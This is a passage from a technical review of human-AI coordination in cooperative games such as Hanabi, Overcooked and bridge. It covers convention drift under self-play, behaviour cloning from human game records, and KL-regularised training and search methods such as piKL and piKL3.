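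Cox and colleagues think people could use the simpler version with a little practice. But in *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (2018), O'Dwyer calls a smaller version impractical because people aren't good at that kind of mental arithmetic, though it transmits only whether the leftmost card is playable. Even if practised partners could do the arithmetic, a stranger who received Alice's colour hint would have no way to know that it encoded a sum.

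Hat guessing shows that players can score very high using signals with almost no connection to the cards they touch. People designed this code, so it isn't evidence that self-play learns such codes. It also needs several listeners. Bard and colleagues report that a bot based on the elaborate version averages 24.89 with five players but only 19.45 with two.

Chirra and colleagues' plain self-play policies average 23.70 with five players, more than a point below that bot. The code may be hard to reach by small steps, because a player who starts encoding sums gains nothing while the others still read hints in the old way. Bard and colleagues point out more generally that a signal's value depends on the whole scheme. Trying one different move at a time can therefore give a misleading estimate of a new scheme's value.

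### Language models told to maximise self-play score

Private codes can also arise without reinforcement learning. Chirra and colleagues had language models write programs to play Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game in which some players can't see which dish to make. A correct delivery earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. On one layout, players produced by plain self-play average 154 points when paired with partners from the same run and −55 when paired with partners from separate runs.

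Chirra and colleagues gave each model up to two hours to write a program, test it with copies of itself and revise it. The model's weights stayed fixed. They compared two sets of instructions. The first told the model to "Maximize only the expected self-play episode return", and the program with the highest self-play score became the final one. The second asked for a program that would work with independently written partners, and let the model judge which of its programs would do that best.

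When given the self-play instructions, stronger models wrote programs with higher self-play scores and larger gaps between self-play and inter-seed scores. Chirra and colleagues interpret this as a greater capacity to exploit specialised conventions. When told instead to write programs that work with unfamiliar partners, the stronger models achieved higher inter-seed scores.

The experiment changed both the goal and the method of choosing the final program, so it doesn't separate their effects. It also measured how well programs agreed with each other, not with people. But selecting for self-play score was enough to produce the gap without gradient descent, so the gap can't be a peculiarity of how neural networks learn.

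To close the gap between self-play scores and scores across training runs, a builder may have to accept lower self-play scores. On Block Grid, a layout that Chirra and colleagues designed, agents trained by plain self-play average 90 when paired with themselves and 31 when paired with agents from other runs. The best results from programs written for unfamiliar partners were 76 in self-play and 69 across runs.

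### Why a working convention resists small changes

The result for clones in the two-signal game is more reassuring. Suppose people use the first code, and a clone has learned it well enough that p and q are both 0.95. The team scores 0.905. Both derivatives are 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.9, so training for score pushes p and q up towards 1, which strengthens the human convention.

To reach the opposite code, the pair would have to pass through much lower scores. If p and q fell together, the score would drop to 0.5 halfway and then recover. If Alice switched alone, the score would drop to 0.05.

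Even a better code wouldn't easily displace the old one. Suppose that success with the opposite code is worth b points instead of 1. The derivative for Alice becomes

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p}=q-b(1-q).$$

When q is 0.95, this stays positive until b exceeds 19. Alice has no reason to move towards a code that is even ten times as good, because Bob would rarely understand her.

Drift must therefore have some other cause. The likely causes come from how training works, and most of the relevant experiments used policies trained from scratch. Training a clone further with no penalty for departing from human play can show whether drift happens, but not which of these causes is responsible.

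### Updating both players while they explore

In self-play, one network usually chooses the moves for both players. An update that changes how the network gives hints can also change how it responds to them.

This removes the protection that a fixed partner would give, though it doesn't start drift by itself, since both derivatives still point towards the existing code. Suppose a disturbance pushes p down to 0.45. If Bob is a fixed human-like partner with q at 0.95, the derivative for Alice is still 0.9, and training restores the convention. If the same disturbance has also pushed q down to 0.45, the derivative is −0.1, and training carries both players to the opposite code. A fixed partner isn't a complete remedy, because a policy can learn to exploit a clone's mistakes.

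Exploration is one possible disturbance. To discover better moves, a policy in training sometimes makes random ones. If Alice picks her signal at random with probability ε, her chance of using the first code becomes

$$p'=(1-\varepsilon)p+\frac{\varepsilon}{2},$$

and the derivative for Bob becomes (1 − ε)(2p − 1). Random signals weaken the pull towards the existing code but don't reverse it.

They can do more damage when Bob has a safe alternative to trusting the signal. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game of this kind, with two equally good conventions and a safe fallback. Suppose ignoring the signal always earns 0.9. If Alice always means to use the first code and ε is 0.1, trusting her earns 0.95, so Bob should trust her. If ε is 0.3, trusting her earns 0.85, so he should ignore her. Once he does, Alice has no reason to signal carefully.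 Game theorists call the result a babbling equilibrium, in which the speaker sends nothing useful, the listener pays no attention, and neither can gain by changing alone.

Hu and Foerster address this conflict in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They note that exploration makes a player's moves less informative to teammates, so during training they let teammates see both the move the player makes and the move it currently considers best. Bob can then learn from Alice's intended signal even when her actual move is random. They designed the method to help agents develop informative codes from scratch. It should also keep exploration from teaching a clone to distrust hints, though it doesn't favour human codes.

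### Untrained value estimates

Many reinforcement learning methods also train an estimate of how many more points will be scored from each situation. The policy becomes more likely to repeat a move if the estimate rises afterwards, and less likely if it falls. A clone has learned which moves people make but not how many points those moves lead to, so the estimate can be almost arbitrary at the start of further training.

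Suppose a human-style hint leads to 18 more points on average and a discard leads to 17, but the untrained value estimate is 3 after the hint and 5 after the discard. Training then makes the discard more likely, although it is the worse move. This happens because the estimate's error differs between the two moves. If the error were the same for both, it would cancel out on average.

The estimate improves as the team plays more games, but by then the team may play differently. If the policy has stopped responding to the hint, an accurate estimate will give the hint a low value. Inaccurate early estimates could therefore leave the policy on the wrong side of the dividing line in the two-signal game, where accurate ones would move it further from the human convention. This is a deduction from how the methods work, and a builder could test it by keeping the clone's moves fixed until the estimate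 is accurate, then comparing the drift with that of an ordinary run.

### Signals that can change meaning at no cost

In the two-signal game, the convention applies in every situation. If it applies in only a fraction f of situations, the derivative for Alice shrinks to f(2q − 1). Chances for a simple finesse came up on 0.35% of turns in the Will-Hanabi bot's three-player games. At that rate, the derivative that keeps the convention in place is about 0.003 instead of 0.9, and the side effects of updates for more common situations can easily outweigh it.

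A signal that the policy has stopped using has no pull at all. Suppose a clone can get its partner to play a red 1 either by naming red or by naming 1, and both work equally well. The convention can then change in three steps:

1. The policy settles into always naming 1. The score doesn't change.
2. Since colour hints no longer occur, the way the policy would respond to one has no effect on the score. The same network handles every situation, so updates made for other reasons alter the response. It happens to become "discard the fourth card".
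3. Getting the partner to discard the fourth card is sometimes useful, so the policy starts naming colours again, now with the new meaning.

The self-play score never falls during this change because the policy avoids low-scoring intermediate strategies. But when a human partner names red to get the red 1 played, the policy now discards a different card.

Fukushima and Puphal provide indirect evidence that a policy can replace one convention with little loss of score. They blocked agents trained by off-belief learning from playing cards in situations where conventions normally helped, so the agents had to make their next-best move. As a control, the researchers blocked equally frequent plays at random.

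Blocking one such situation lowered the score only slightly more than the random blocks did, partly because the blocked plays reappeared in other situations. Blocking several situations at once lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the drops from blocking them one at a time added up to only 0.77. The agents evidently had several ways to reach the same result, and their score fell substantially only when many of these were blocked together.

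This experiment shows that the score can do little to protect any single convention, even one the policy uses often. A human partner who relies on that convention may lose much more than the policy does if it disappears. The experiment involved no retraining, so it doesn't show drift.

### Situations missing from the human games

A clone can follow human conventions only in situations that resemble its training games. In an unfamiliar position, it guesses from other positions, and p and q may be close to 1/2. The policy is then in much the same state for that position as one that starts from scratch. Training for score settles on a code there, and whether people would recognise it is a matter of chance.

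Online players often abandon imperfect games, so records of human play underrepresent the positions that follow a serious mistake. Selecting games for a dataset can widen this gap. According to Fukushima and Puphal, the 1,858 two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released average 23.45 points, compared with 18.52 for a broader sample from the same site. A clone trained on the released games has few examples of how people play when a game goes badly.

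Further training also takes the policy into positions that people seldom reach. Suppose each move has a 1% chance of taking play out of familiar positions for the rest of the game. The chance that this happens within 60 moves is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. If the policy learns a new signalling code in the unfamiliar positions, parts of that code can spread to familiar ones because the same network handles both.

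More human games would fill some of the gaps, but the best methods already need many. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) introduces piKL3, which keeps both search and reinforcement learning close to a policy learned from human games. According to the paper, the method's main limitation is the amount of data needed to learn that first policy.

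## Imitating recorded human games

The most direct way to give a policy human conventions is behaviour cloning, which trains it to predict the moves people made in recorded games. Nobody has to list the conventions or design a reward for them. Most methods that use human games start from a cloned policy.

### From game records to a clone

Hu, Wu and colleagues, who introduced piKL3 in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, and Dizdarević and colleagues trained their Hanabi clones in much the same way:

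1. **Split each game by player.** A two-player game becomes two training examples, one for each seat. Each contains only what that player could see.
2. **Predict every move.** A recurrent network, which carries a memory from turn to turn, reads the history τ and outputs a probability for each action.
3. **Compare the prediction with the recorded move.** The cross-entropy loss for a move a is −ln π(a | τ). If the network gave the person's move a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. If it gave the move 0.05, the loss is 3.00. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss.
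4. **Shuffle the colours.** The five colours are interchangeable in the rules, so the researchers relabel them at random in both the history and the recorded move. One game can then appear in up to 120 versions.
5. **Choose a checkpoint**, a saved copy of the network. Hu and colleagues kept the one that best predicted moves in games held back from training. Dizdarević and colleagues had the network play 5,000 games with itself after each pass through the data, and kept the one with the highest average score.

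The loss has a simple interpretation. If people in some situation choose their moves with probabilities P, the average loss there is

$$-\sum_a P(a)\ln\pi(a\mid\tau)=H(P)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\pi),$$

where H(P) measures how unpredictable people are and doesn't depend on the network. Reducing the loss therefore means reducing the KL divergence from human play to the clone.

Two of the steps affect which conventions survive. Colour shuffling suits the H-Group rules described earlier, which treat all colours alike, but it would erase a habit tied to one colour. Choosing a checkpoint by self-play score favours habits that work well when the model plays with copies of itself, though every candidate checkpoint learned only from human moves.

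### Two datasets and two groups of players

The two teams used games from different websites:

| | Board Game Arena | hanab.live |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two-player games | about 240,000 | 101,096 |
| Average human score | 15.88 | 23.09 |
| Human moves the clone predicts | 63.6% | about 67% |
| Clone's self-play score | 19.72 | 19.6 and 19.0 |

Hu and colleagues took every Board Game Arena game from a certain period, without filtering. The lowest score among the two-player hanab.live games is 1, so under strict scoring, which gives zero to a game that ends on a third failed play, the dataset apparently contains no such games.

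The two groups of people score seven points apart, but their clones score about the same as each other. The Board Game Arena clone does better than the people it copied, partly, according to Hu and colleagues, because it always takes the most probable move. It therefore rarely makes a blunder that only one player in ten would make. The two hanab.live clones score 3.5 to 4 points less than the people they copied, mainly because they sometimes lose all three lives.

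A clone copies the conventions of the people whose games it was trained on. Hu and colleagues used games from Board Game Arena and note that experts tend to play on other sites, so their clone mostly represents casual players. A clone trained on hanab.live games is a better model of H-Group players but may misread a casual partner.

Mixing groups causes a further problem. Suppose 60% of human pairs in the two-signal game use the first code and 40% use the opposite one. Every pair scores 1. A clone that can't tell the pairs apart learns p = q = 0.6. If it chooses moves with those probabilities, it scores 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 with itself. If it always takes the more likely move, it scores 1 with itself but averages 0.6 with the human players.

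In a longer game, a partner's early moves can reveal which signalling convention they use. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that their networks take the partner's past actions into account, so a fixed network can still respond differently to different partners. But this works only if the records contain enough games played with each convention.

A dataset can also contain many games from relatively few people. After keeping only completed games and excluding bots, Fukushima and Puphal had 425 hanab.live games by 155 players. Because the same pairs often played together, the researchers calculated their error margins by pair instead of by game. A builder should check whether a few regular pairs made most of the moves.

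### Why clones break down

A clone's own mistakes can lead it into unfamiliar positions, where it has to guess. Suppose Alice and Bob are both clones, and Alice gives Bob a hint about his green 1 when a green 1 is already on the table. Bob takes the hint as a signal to play the card, and the team loses a life. The new position has fewer close matches in the training games, so the next move is more likely to be wrong. After two more failed plays, the team scores zero.

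The clones from which Dizdarević and colleagues built their human proxies often failed this way:

| Clone | Average score | Games scoring zero | Average of other games |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two players, first | 19.6 | 11.4% | 22.1 |
| Two players, second | 19.0 | 17.7% | 23.0 |
| Three players, first | 5.2 | 75.8% | 21.4 |
| Three players, second | 7.3 | 66.0% | 21.5 |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. When a clone avoids a zero, it scores nearly as well as the people it copied, who averaged 23.09 with two players and 22.94 with three. The clones' nonzero games may include more of the easy deals, but the clones seem to have learned how to play without a way to recover from mistakes.

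A clone can score higher with better partners. In a separate set of games, one three-player clone averaged 7.19 with copies of itself and 18.92 with two human proxies. It had evidently learned enough of the conventions to cooperate with players who made fewer mistakes.

Dizdarević and colleagues had fewer than half as many three-player games to train on, and their three-player clones predicted only 51% of human moves. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of less data from that of the harder game.

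Clones also fail in other games. Carroll, Shah and colleagues trained clones on recorded human games of a simplified Overcooked in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Some clones got stuck repeating one action, such as walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in the same place. A similar rule would be risky in Hanabi, where a partner would try to read meaning into a random hint.

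Carroll and colleagues suggest a more general remedy, which is to have people play with the current policy, add those games to the data and retrain the clone. The added games record what people do in the positions that the policy creates. However, the builder must keep recruiting players throughout training.

### Training a partner for the clone

The usual next step is to keep the clone fixed and train a second policy to score well with it. If h is the clone, this best response is the policy that maximises the cross-play score defined earlier:

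$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathrm{XP}(\pi,h).$$

The clone is now part of the environment, like the shuffled deck. In the two-signal game, this kind of fixed partner preserved the convention.

Carroll and colleagues tested this in Overcooked, where two cooks put onions in a pot and serve the soup. They collected 12 to 17 human games on each of five kitchen layouts and split each set in half. They trained one clone on each half, using the first as the practice partner and the second for testing. The best response began in self-play, then gradually switched to playing with the practice partner.

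When paired with the test clone, the best response scored higher than policies trained by self-play, and the practice clone generally scored in between. The result was weaker in a study with 60 people. One layout shows where the advantage came from. Self-play policies had learned to use only one of two pots and waited there while their partner filled the other. The best response used both pots because the clone did, like the people it copied.

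The experiment also showed that performance depends heavily on the clone's accuracy. A policy trained directly with the test clone did better still. Carroll and colleagues tried a planning program built to assume that its partner would move exactly like the practice clone. The program got stuck in loops when it was paired with the test clone.

### Exploiting the clone's undefined reactions

The clone's reactions to hints that people never give are also accidental, because the recorded games contain no examples of them. A best response to the clone can learn to use these reactions.

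Suppose Bob's newest card is playable, and Alice can choose between an ordinary hint and one that touches only cards the team no longer needs:

| Alice's hint | Chance that the clone plays the card | Chance that a person plays it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary play hint | 80% | 95% |
| Hint about useless cards | 90% | 10% |

These numbers are invented, but they show the incentive. Training with the clone favours the hint that looks useless because it works more often. A person who gets the same hint will probably be baffled. Hu and colleagues warn that people may abandon their usual habits, or quit, if they decide their partner makes no sense.

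Hu and colleagues suspected something like this in their own best response. It averaged 23.19 with the clone, which averages only 19.72 with itself. They saw such a high score with a weak partner as a sign of possible overfitting, meaning that the policy had adapted to flaws in this particular clone.

The best response to the clone can be compared with a best response to a stronger human model, which was made by improving the clone with search. Depending on its settings, the stronger model averaged 21.81 to 22.66 when paired with itself, and its best response averaged 22.99 to 23.34 when paired with it. Making the human model two or three points stronger therefore barely changed the score it reached with its best response. The comparison isn't exact, because training also kept the second best response close to human play, which may have lowered its score.

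A good player can also score highly with a weak partner by avoiding hints that the partner tends to misread and by repairing the partner's mistakes. The human proxies raised the three-player clone's score by almost 12 points although they had not trained with it. The score of 23.19 therefore supports the suspicion but does not prove it, and the best response still did fairly well in games with people.

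Testing an agent with a partner it didn't train with gives better evidence. Dizdarević and colleagues trained a best response to a clone built from their full two-player dataset, then tested it with the human proxies. It averaged 22.59, close to the 22.76 that the proxies averaged among themselves. The result gives little sign that the agent exploited the clone's accidental reactions, but the proxies began as clones of the same games and may share those reactions.

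The best response was much worse than the proxies at predicting people's moves. Its cross-entropy loss on human moves was 5.00, compared with 0.54 for the proxies. It therefore typically assigned the person's actual move a probability of 0.7%, compared with 58% for the proxies.

Overconfidence may explain part of the difference. A policy trained for score often puts nearly all its probability on one move, so its loss is high whenever a person makes a different but equally sensible one. Even so, the result shows that a policy can work well with human-like partners without choosing the moves they would. A builder who wants the policy to follow human conventions needs to compare its moves with human moves as well as measure its score.

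### Adding human moves to self-play

Instead of training a fixed model of people, a builder can add an imitation loss to self-play. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, used a small set D of recorded moves to steer training towards the convention that a group already follows. In essence, their method maximises

$$J(\pi)+w\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(\tau,a)\in D}\ln\pi(a\mid\tau),$$

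where w sets how much the recorded moves count. The first term rewards a high score, and the second rewards agreement with the records.

In the two-signal game, suppose everyone in the records uses the first code. The derivatives that guide training become

$$2q-1+\frac{w}{p}\quad\text{for Alice},\qquad 2p-1+\frac{w}{q}\quad\text{for Bob}.$$

In runs where p and q start equal, setting w to 0.1 lowers the dividing line from 0.5 to about 0.36. If w is above 0.125, every such run reaches the human code.

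Lerer and Peysakhovich proved a related result for a simpler method, in which players take turns switching to their best response and the recorded moves only set the starting policy. The result applies to games in which following a convention becomes more worthwhile as the partner follows it more closely. In those games, the recorded moves never reduce the set of starting points that lead to the group's convention, and some recorded moves enlarge it.

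They tested the full method in three games:

- **Traffic.** Ten agents moved around a grid and lost points for collisions. Separate self-play runs settled on driving on the left or on the right. Twenty recorded moves, two for each agent, were enough to steer a new agent to the right convention for its group.
- **Language.** A speaker used one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, which allows at least 6,840 incompatible codes. Cloning alone worked for the speaker, who only had to learn three symbols. It failed badly for the listener, who also had to learn how to move. The combined method worked for both.
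- **Stag hunt.** Two agents could each collect plants for a small, safe reward or catch a stag together for a larger one. Ordinary self-play never learned to hunt together. With a moderate number of recorded moves from hunters, the combined method often did.

The method's imitation term helps prevent convention drift because it applies to every recorded position, including those the policy no longer reaches in its own games. In the earlier example of a clone that stopped naming colours, the recorded responses to colour hints would keep training it to interpret those hints as humans do.

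A constant weight can also create new stopping points. In the two-signal game with w at 0.1, if p and q start below 0.36, they settle at about 0.14 and the policy mixes the two codes. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest reducing the weight to zero over time to rule this out, although a constant weight caused no visible problems in their experiments. Reducing the weight to zero would also remove the protection for signals the policy no longer uses.

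*Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) recommends using the data in both ways, first to train a starting model on the recorded moves and then in the imitation loss. But the method assumes that the group already plays an equilibrium. Carroll and colleagues chose a best response to a clone because people make mistakes and don't play an equilibrium. Hu and colleagues add that the method may not capture a large group of players with different skill levels. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested only with trained agents as partners, in games less complex than Hanabi.

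### Bridge bidding

In bridge, two partnerships compete, and each player holds 13 cards. In the auction, a bid names a number of tricks and a trump suit, or no trumps, and each bid must be higher than the last. The final bid sets the target for the play. By convention, partners use the lower bids to describe their hands, and some partnerships keep hundreds of pages of notes on what their bids mean.

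Lockhart, Burch and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding*, wanted to improve a policy's bidding while keeping it compatible with an existing system. They trained a clone of WBridge5, a strong hand-written program, on a million deals in which it followed Standard American Yellow Card, a simple system popular with casual online partners. The clone predicted 93.9% of the program's calls. One program using one system is probably much easier to imitate than a crowd of Hanabi players.

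They then improved the policy by search. For each promising call, the search sampled deals that fitted the auction so far, simulated the remaining bids and scored the final contract. It then adjusted the policy's probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a)\propto\pi_{\text{old}}(a)\exp\left(\frac{V(a)}{t\sqrt{R}}\right).$$

Here V(a) is the total score over R simulated auctions, and t controls how far one search can move the policy. The network learned to imitate the adjusted policy, and the process repeated.

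In one version, the simulated partner was always the original clone. A new code that the clone didn't understand therefore scored badly. In the other version, the partner was the latest policy, as in self-play. Lockhart and colleagues measured the results in International Match Points (IMPs), a standard scale for differences in bridge scores:

| Policy | As WBridge5's partner | As a pair against WBridge5 |
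|---|---:|---:|
| Clone | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| Trained with the clone | +0.28 | +0.36 |
| Trained with itself | +0.11 | +0.57 |
| Trained with the clone, plus search during play | +0.48 | +0.56 |
| Trained with itself, plus search during play | +0.12 | +0.85 |

All figures are IMPs per deal, with standard errors of 0.04 to 0.07. A positive number in the first column means the policy was a better partner for WBridge5 than another copy of WBridge5 was. Training with the fixed clone produced a better partner for WBridge5 than self-play did, but self-play produced the stronger pair.

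Even the policy trained with itself remained compatible. Lockhart and colleagues credit its strong starting point and the gradual updates. The search also had little chance to discover an unfamiliar code, because it considered at most four calls, and only those to which the current policy gave a probability of at least one in 10,000. Convention drift therefore depends on how training explores as well as on the choice of partner.

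Policies trained against the fixed clone beat it but did not do well against WBridge5 itself, so Lockhart and colleagues used the latest policy as the simulated opponent instead. They recall an older example from Matthew Ginsberg, who wrote the bridge program GIB. If a model of the opponents always responds foolishly to a bid of seven diamonds, a search program will make that bid far too often, even though real opponents won't make the same mistake.

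In a small trial with one human expert, who was also one of the researchers, the policy trained with the clone was a better partner than WBridge5 by 0.97 IMPs per deal. This is weak evidence, because the trial had only 32 deals and the standard error was 0.76. The expert found that the policy kept to the Yellow Card system and differed from WBridge5 in judgement. Lockhart and colleagues caution that their approach needs a dataset in which everyone uses the same conventions.

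Later work raised the score but didn't test compatibility. Kita, Koyamada and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI*, trained a policy to imitate similar Yellow Card data, then trained it further by self-play against earlier versions of itself. Nothing in the self-play stage kept the policy close to the one learned by imitation. The final policy beat WBridge5 by 1.24 IMPs per deal. Without the imitation stage, the policy couldn't beat WBridge5 even with twice as many training steps.

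The human system was thus a valuable starting point, but the result doesn't show how much of it remained. Lockhart and colleagues point out that a policy can gain points by confusing WBridge5 with unexpected conventions, though real bridge players must disclose theirs. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reported that its search programs had average win rates below 16% against WBridge5. Each program partnered another of the same type, so the test did not measure how well they play with unfamiliar partners.

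Ben, a bridge robot on Bridge Base Online (BBO), shows how closely a clone depends on its training data. *Ben on BBO* (2024), by Ben's developer, explains that Ben has no programmed bidding rules and that different versions learned to bid like the robots GIB or Argine, or like people. According to BBO's *Five unique bridge robots versus human skill*, one version learned from 100 million hands. The open-source version described in Dali's *Bridge Engine* (2022) plays only the 2/1 system and assumes that its opponents play it too.

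Even a very large dataset doesn't guarantee that a clone will get an exact convention right. Before bidding for nearly all the tricks, a player can use the Blackwood convention to ask how many key cards (the aces and the king of trumps) their partner holds. A user on *Ben on BBO* reported that Ben had answered "0 or 3" when it held two. The developer agreed that programming the answers by hand would be better. He had already suggested using written rules where a convention clearly applies and the network where the system notes don't cover the situation.

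## Training for score with a penalty for leaving human play

A clone follows human conventions but often can't recover from its own mistakes, and further training for score can erode the conventions. A common compromise is to train for score while penalising the policy for departing from human play. The clone stays fixed as the reference policy, and the weight λ scales the penalty.

### The rule for a single move

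Take one decision in a game. Let Q(a) be the expected final score after action a, ρ(a) the probability that the reference policy gives the action, and π(a) the probability that the new policy gives it. The new policy should maximise

$$F(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\rho).$$

The best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\rho(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a\rho(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

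To see why, take logarithms of the first equation, which gives Q(a) = λ ln(π\*(a)/ρ(a)) + λ ln Z. Putting this into F leaves

$$F(\pi)=\lambda\ln Z-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the best choice.

Suppose Alice can choose among three hints. The clone gives the first one 70% of the time and the odd one only 5% of the time, but the odd hint is worth half a point more:

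| Hint | Clone | Value Q | λ = 10 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 70% | 20.0 | 70% | 66% | 8% |
| Less common | 25% | 20.1 | 25% | 26% | 8% |
| Odd | 5% | 20.5 | 5% | 8% | 84% |

At λ = 10 Alice plays almost exactly like the clone. At λ = 1 she gives the unusual hint slightly more often, and at λ = 0.1 she gives it most of the time.

The penalty weight λ sets how many extra points it takes to outweigh human habit. The clone gives the ordinary hint 14 times as often as the odd one, so the odd hint must be worth λ ln 14, or 2.64λ, more points before Alice is equally likely to give either. The required gain is 2.64 points at λ = 1 and 0.26 points at λ = 0.1. If she always gives the most probable hint, she switches to the odd one when λ falls below about 0.19.

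The rule also limits how far the policy can move from the clone. Since π\* does at least as well on F as the clone, its divergence from the clone can't exceed the points it gains divided by λ. If the clone gives an action zero probability, so does the new policy, however many points the action would gain.

This assumes that the value estimates are accurate. If Alice overestimates the value of the odd hint by half a point, she changes her play as she would for a real half-point advantage, and when λ is small, the penalty does little to prevent this.

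### How the penalty protects a convention

The value of a hint depends on how the partner reads it, so the penalty has to work on both players. In the earlier game with two signals, a correct reading scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Suppose that the clone uses and reads the human code with probability 0.95. Applying the rule to Alice gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}+\frac{2q-1}{\lambda},$$

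and Bob's equation is the same with p and q exchanged.

When λ is above about 0.156, the two equations have only one solution, which is close to the human code, so training brings the pair back even if a disturbance has pushed both players to the opposite code. At λ = 0.1 the opposite code is stable again, but the dividing line between the two codes falls from 0.5 to about 0.31, so it takes a larger disturbance to push the players away from the human code.

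The threshold is higher for conventions that affect the score more, because once both players have switched to the opposite code, a player who switches back alone loses more points. If a misread signal loses three points instead of one, λ must exceed about 0.47 to rule out the opposite code.

The penalty also affects choices that make no difference to the score. In the earlier example of signals that change meaning without lowering the score, the policy began by always naming 1, although naming red worked equally well. Suppose the clone names each half the time. Always naming 1 now adds a penalty of λ ln 2 at every such decision, which pushes the policy to keep using colour hints. Because the hints stay in use, training continues to correct how the policy responds to them.

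The penalty protects human conventions only in positions that come up in training games, and only if the clone has learned those conventions. Where the clone's predictions of human play are unreliable, the penalty still keeps the policy close to them.

### piKL: search near a clone

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a family of methods called piKL, which applies the rule during search. In Hanabi, a player using piKL does the following on each turn:

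1. A neural network looks at the game so far and proposes hands that the player might be holding.
2. The program tries every legal action on a sample of these hands and plays each game to the end, with both players following the clone. It simulates about 10,000 games in all, and the average final score after an action is Q(a).
3. It multiplies the clone's probability for each action by exp(Q(a)/λ), then picks the action with the highest result. In another version, it draws an action at random in proportion to the results.

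The clone's network doesn't change. Since the simulated partner is also the clone, a hint in a newly invented code usually gets a low value. The search can still exploit the clone's accidental reactions, but the penalty discourages this because hints that do so usually have a low probability under the clone.

Jacob and colleagues tested the method with a clone of Board Game Arena players. They measured how often the search chose the move that a person had made, then had the programs play 4,000 games, always taking the top-ranked action:

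| λ | Human moves predicted | Score, one player searches | Score, both players search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (no penalty) | 25.3% | 22.78 | 19.98 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.07 | 23.72 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 22.76 | 23.39 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 22.41 | 22.93 |
| Clone without search | 63.6% | 19.72 | 19.72 |

Search without a penalty predicts barely a quarter of human moves. It also scores poorly when both players use it, because each assumes the other is following the clone when neither is. With λ at 0.5, both players stay close enough to the clone that this assumption is roughly right, and the score rises by almost four points.

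At λ = 10, the search predicted human moves about as well as the clone did, and the pair still averaged 21.98. Jacob and colleagues looked through the games and found that the search mostly removed blunders while keeping human-like signals. A move that throws away the whole game loses so many points that the search avoids it even under a strong penalty for leaving human play. Two sensible hints often differ by only a fraction of a point, so the search chooses the one to which the clone assigns a higher probability.

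The weights are specific to the scale of Hanabi's scores, because doubling both λ and every value leaves the rule unchanged. Jacob and colleagues needed much smaller weights in the board game Diplomacy, where their scores lay between 0 and 1.

### The three stages of piKL3

The piKL3 method uses the rule three times, with a different purpose and a different λ each time.

**Modelling players of several strengths.** Hu and colleagues wanted partners ranging from average to very strong, but a single clone represents an average player. They had pairs of piKL players play 250,000 games, with each player drawing its own λ for each game from a range around 1, 2, 5 or 10. A player with a low λ searches more freely and plays better, while one with a high λ stays closer to ordinary human play.

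The researchers then trained a new network to imitate these games, with an input showing which of the four ranges the player's λ came from. One network can therefore imitate several levels of skill. The method can be repeated, with each round's search simulating the latest network. The penalty always refers to the original clone, so small departures can't accumulate from round to round. In Hanabi one round was enough, though generating the games still took 500 graphics processors 42 hours.

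**Training a best response.** The next policy learns to play with the network from the first stage, which stays fixed and imitates a randomly chosen skill level in each game. Hu and colleagues used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action and normally picks the highest. They changed the choice to

$$a=\arg\max_a\left[Q(a)+\lambda\ln\rho(a)\right],$$

with the original clone as ρ and λ at 0.1. This picks the same action as the most probable one under the rule above. The logarithm affects only the choice, so Q(a) remains an estimate in points.

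With λ this small, the penalty mainly affects choices between moves of nearly equal value. Among the three hints, the agent would still choose the odd one, because its half-point advantage exceeds the 0.26 points needed. If the clone gave a hint only one time in 10,000, that hint would have to be worth 0.89 points more than the ordinary one, so the agent would reject it if its advantage were also half a point.

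Real partners take the game into positions that never came up in training, where the best-response policy may make a terrible move. The finished player therefore searches before each turn, with λ set to 2. The reference policy is now the best-response policy, and the search assumes that the partner plays like the model from the first stage.

At this weight, the search rarely overrides the best response. If the best response gives one action a probability of 95% and another 5%, the second replaces the first only if it is worth at least 2 ln 19 (about 5.9) more points, which is roughly what a serious blunder loses. Because the reference policy here is the best response rather than the clone, the last stage keeps human conventions only as far as the best response has kept them.

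In games with expert players, piKL3 averaged about a point more than an ordinary best response to a clone, although the difference could be due to chance. Hu and colleagues couldn't collect enough games to test the stages separately, so their results don't show how much each of the three penalties contributed.

### How the human proxies were trained

Dizdarević and colleagues used a simpler procedure for the human proxies. They started each proxy as an exact copy of its clone, then trained it in self-play for five billion steps. The training method was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much one update can change the probability of an action. Every update reduced a mixture of two losses:

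$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\mathrm{PPO}}+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho\,\|\,\pi),$$

where the PPO loss falls as the policy scores better, and ρ is the clone.

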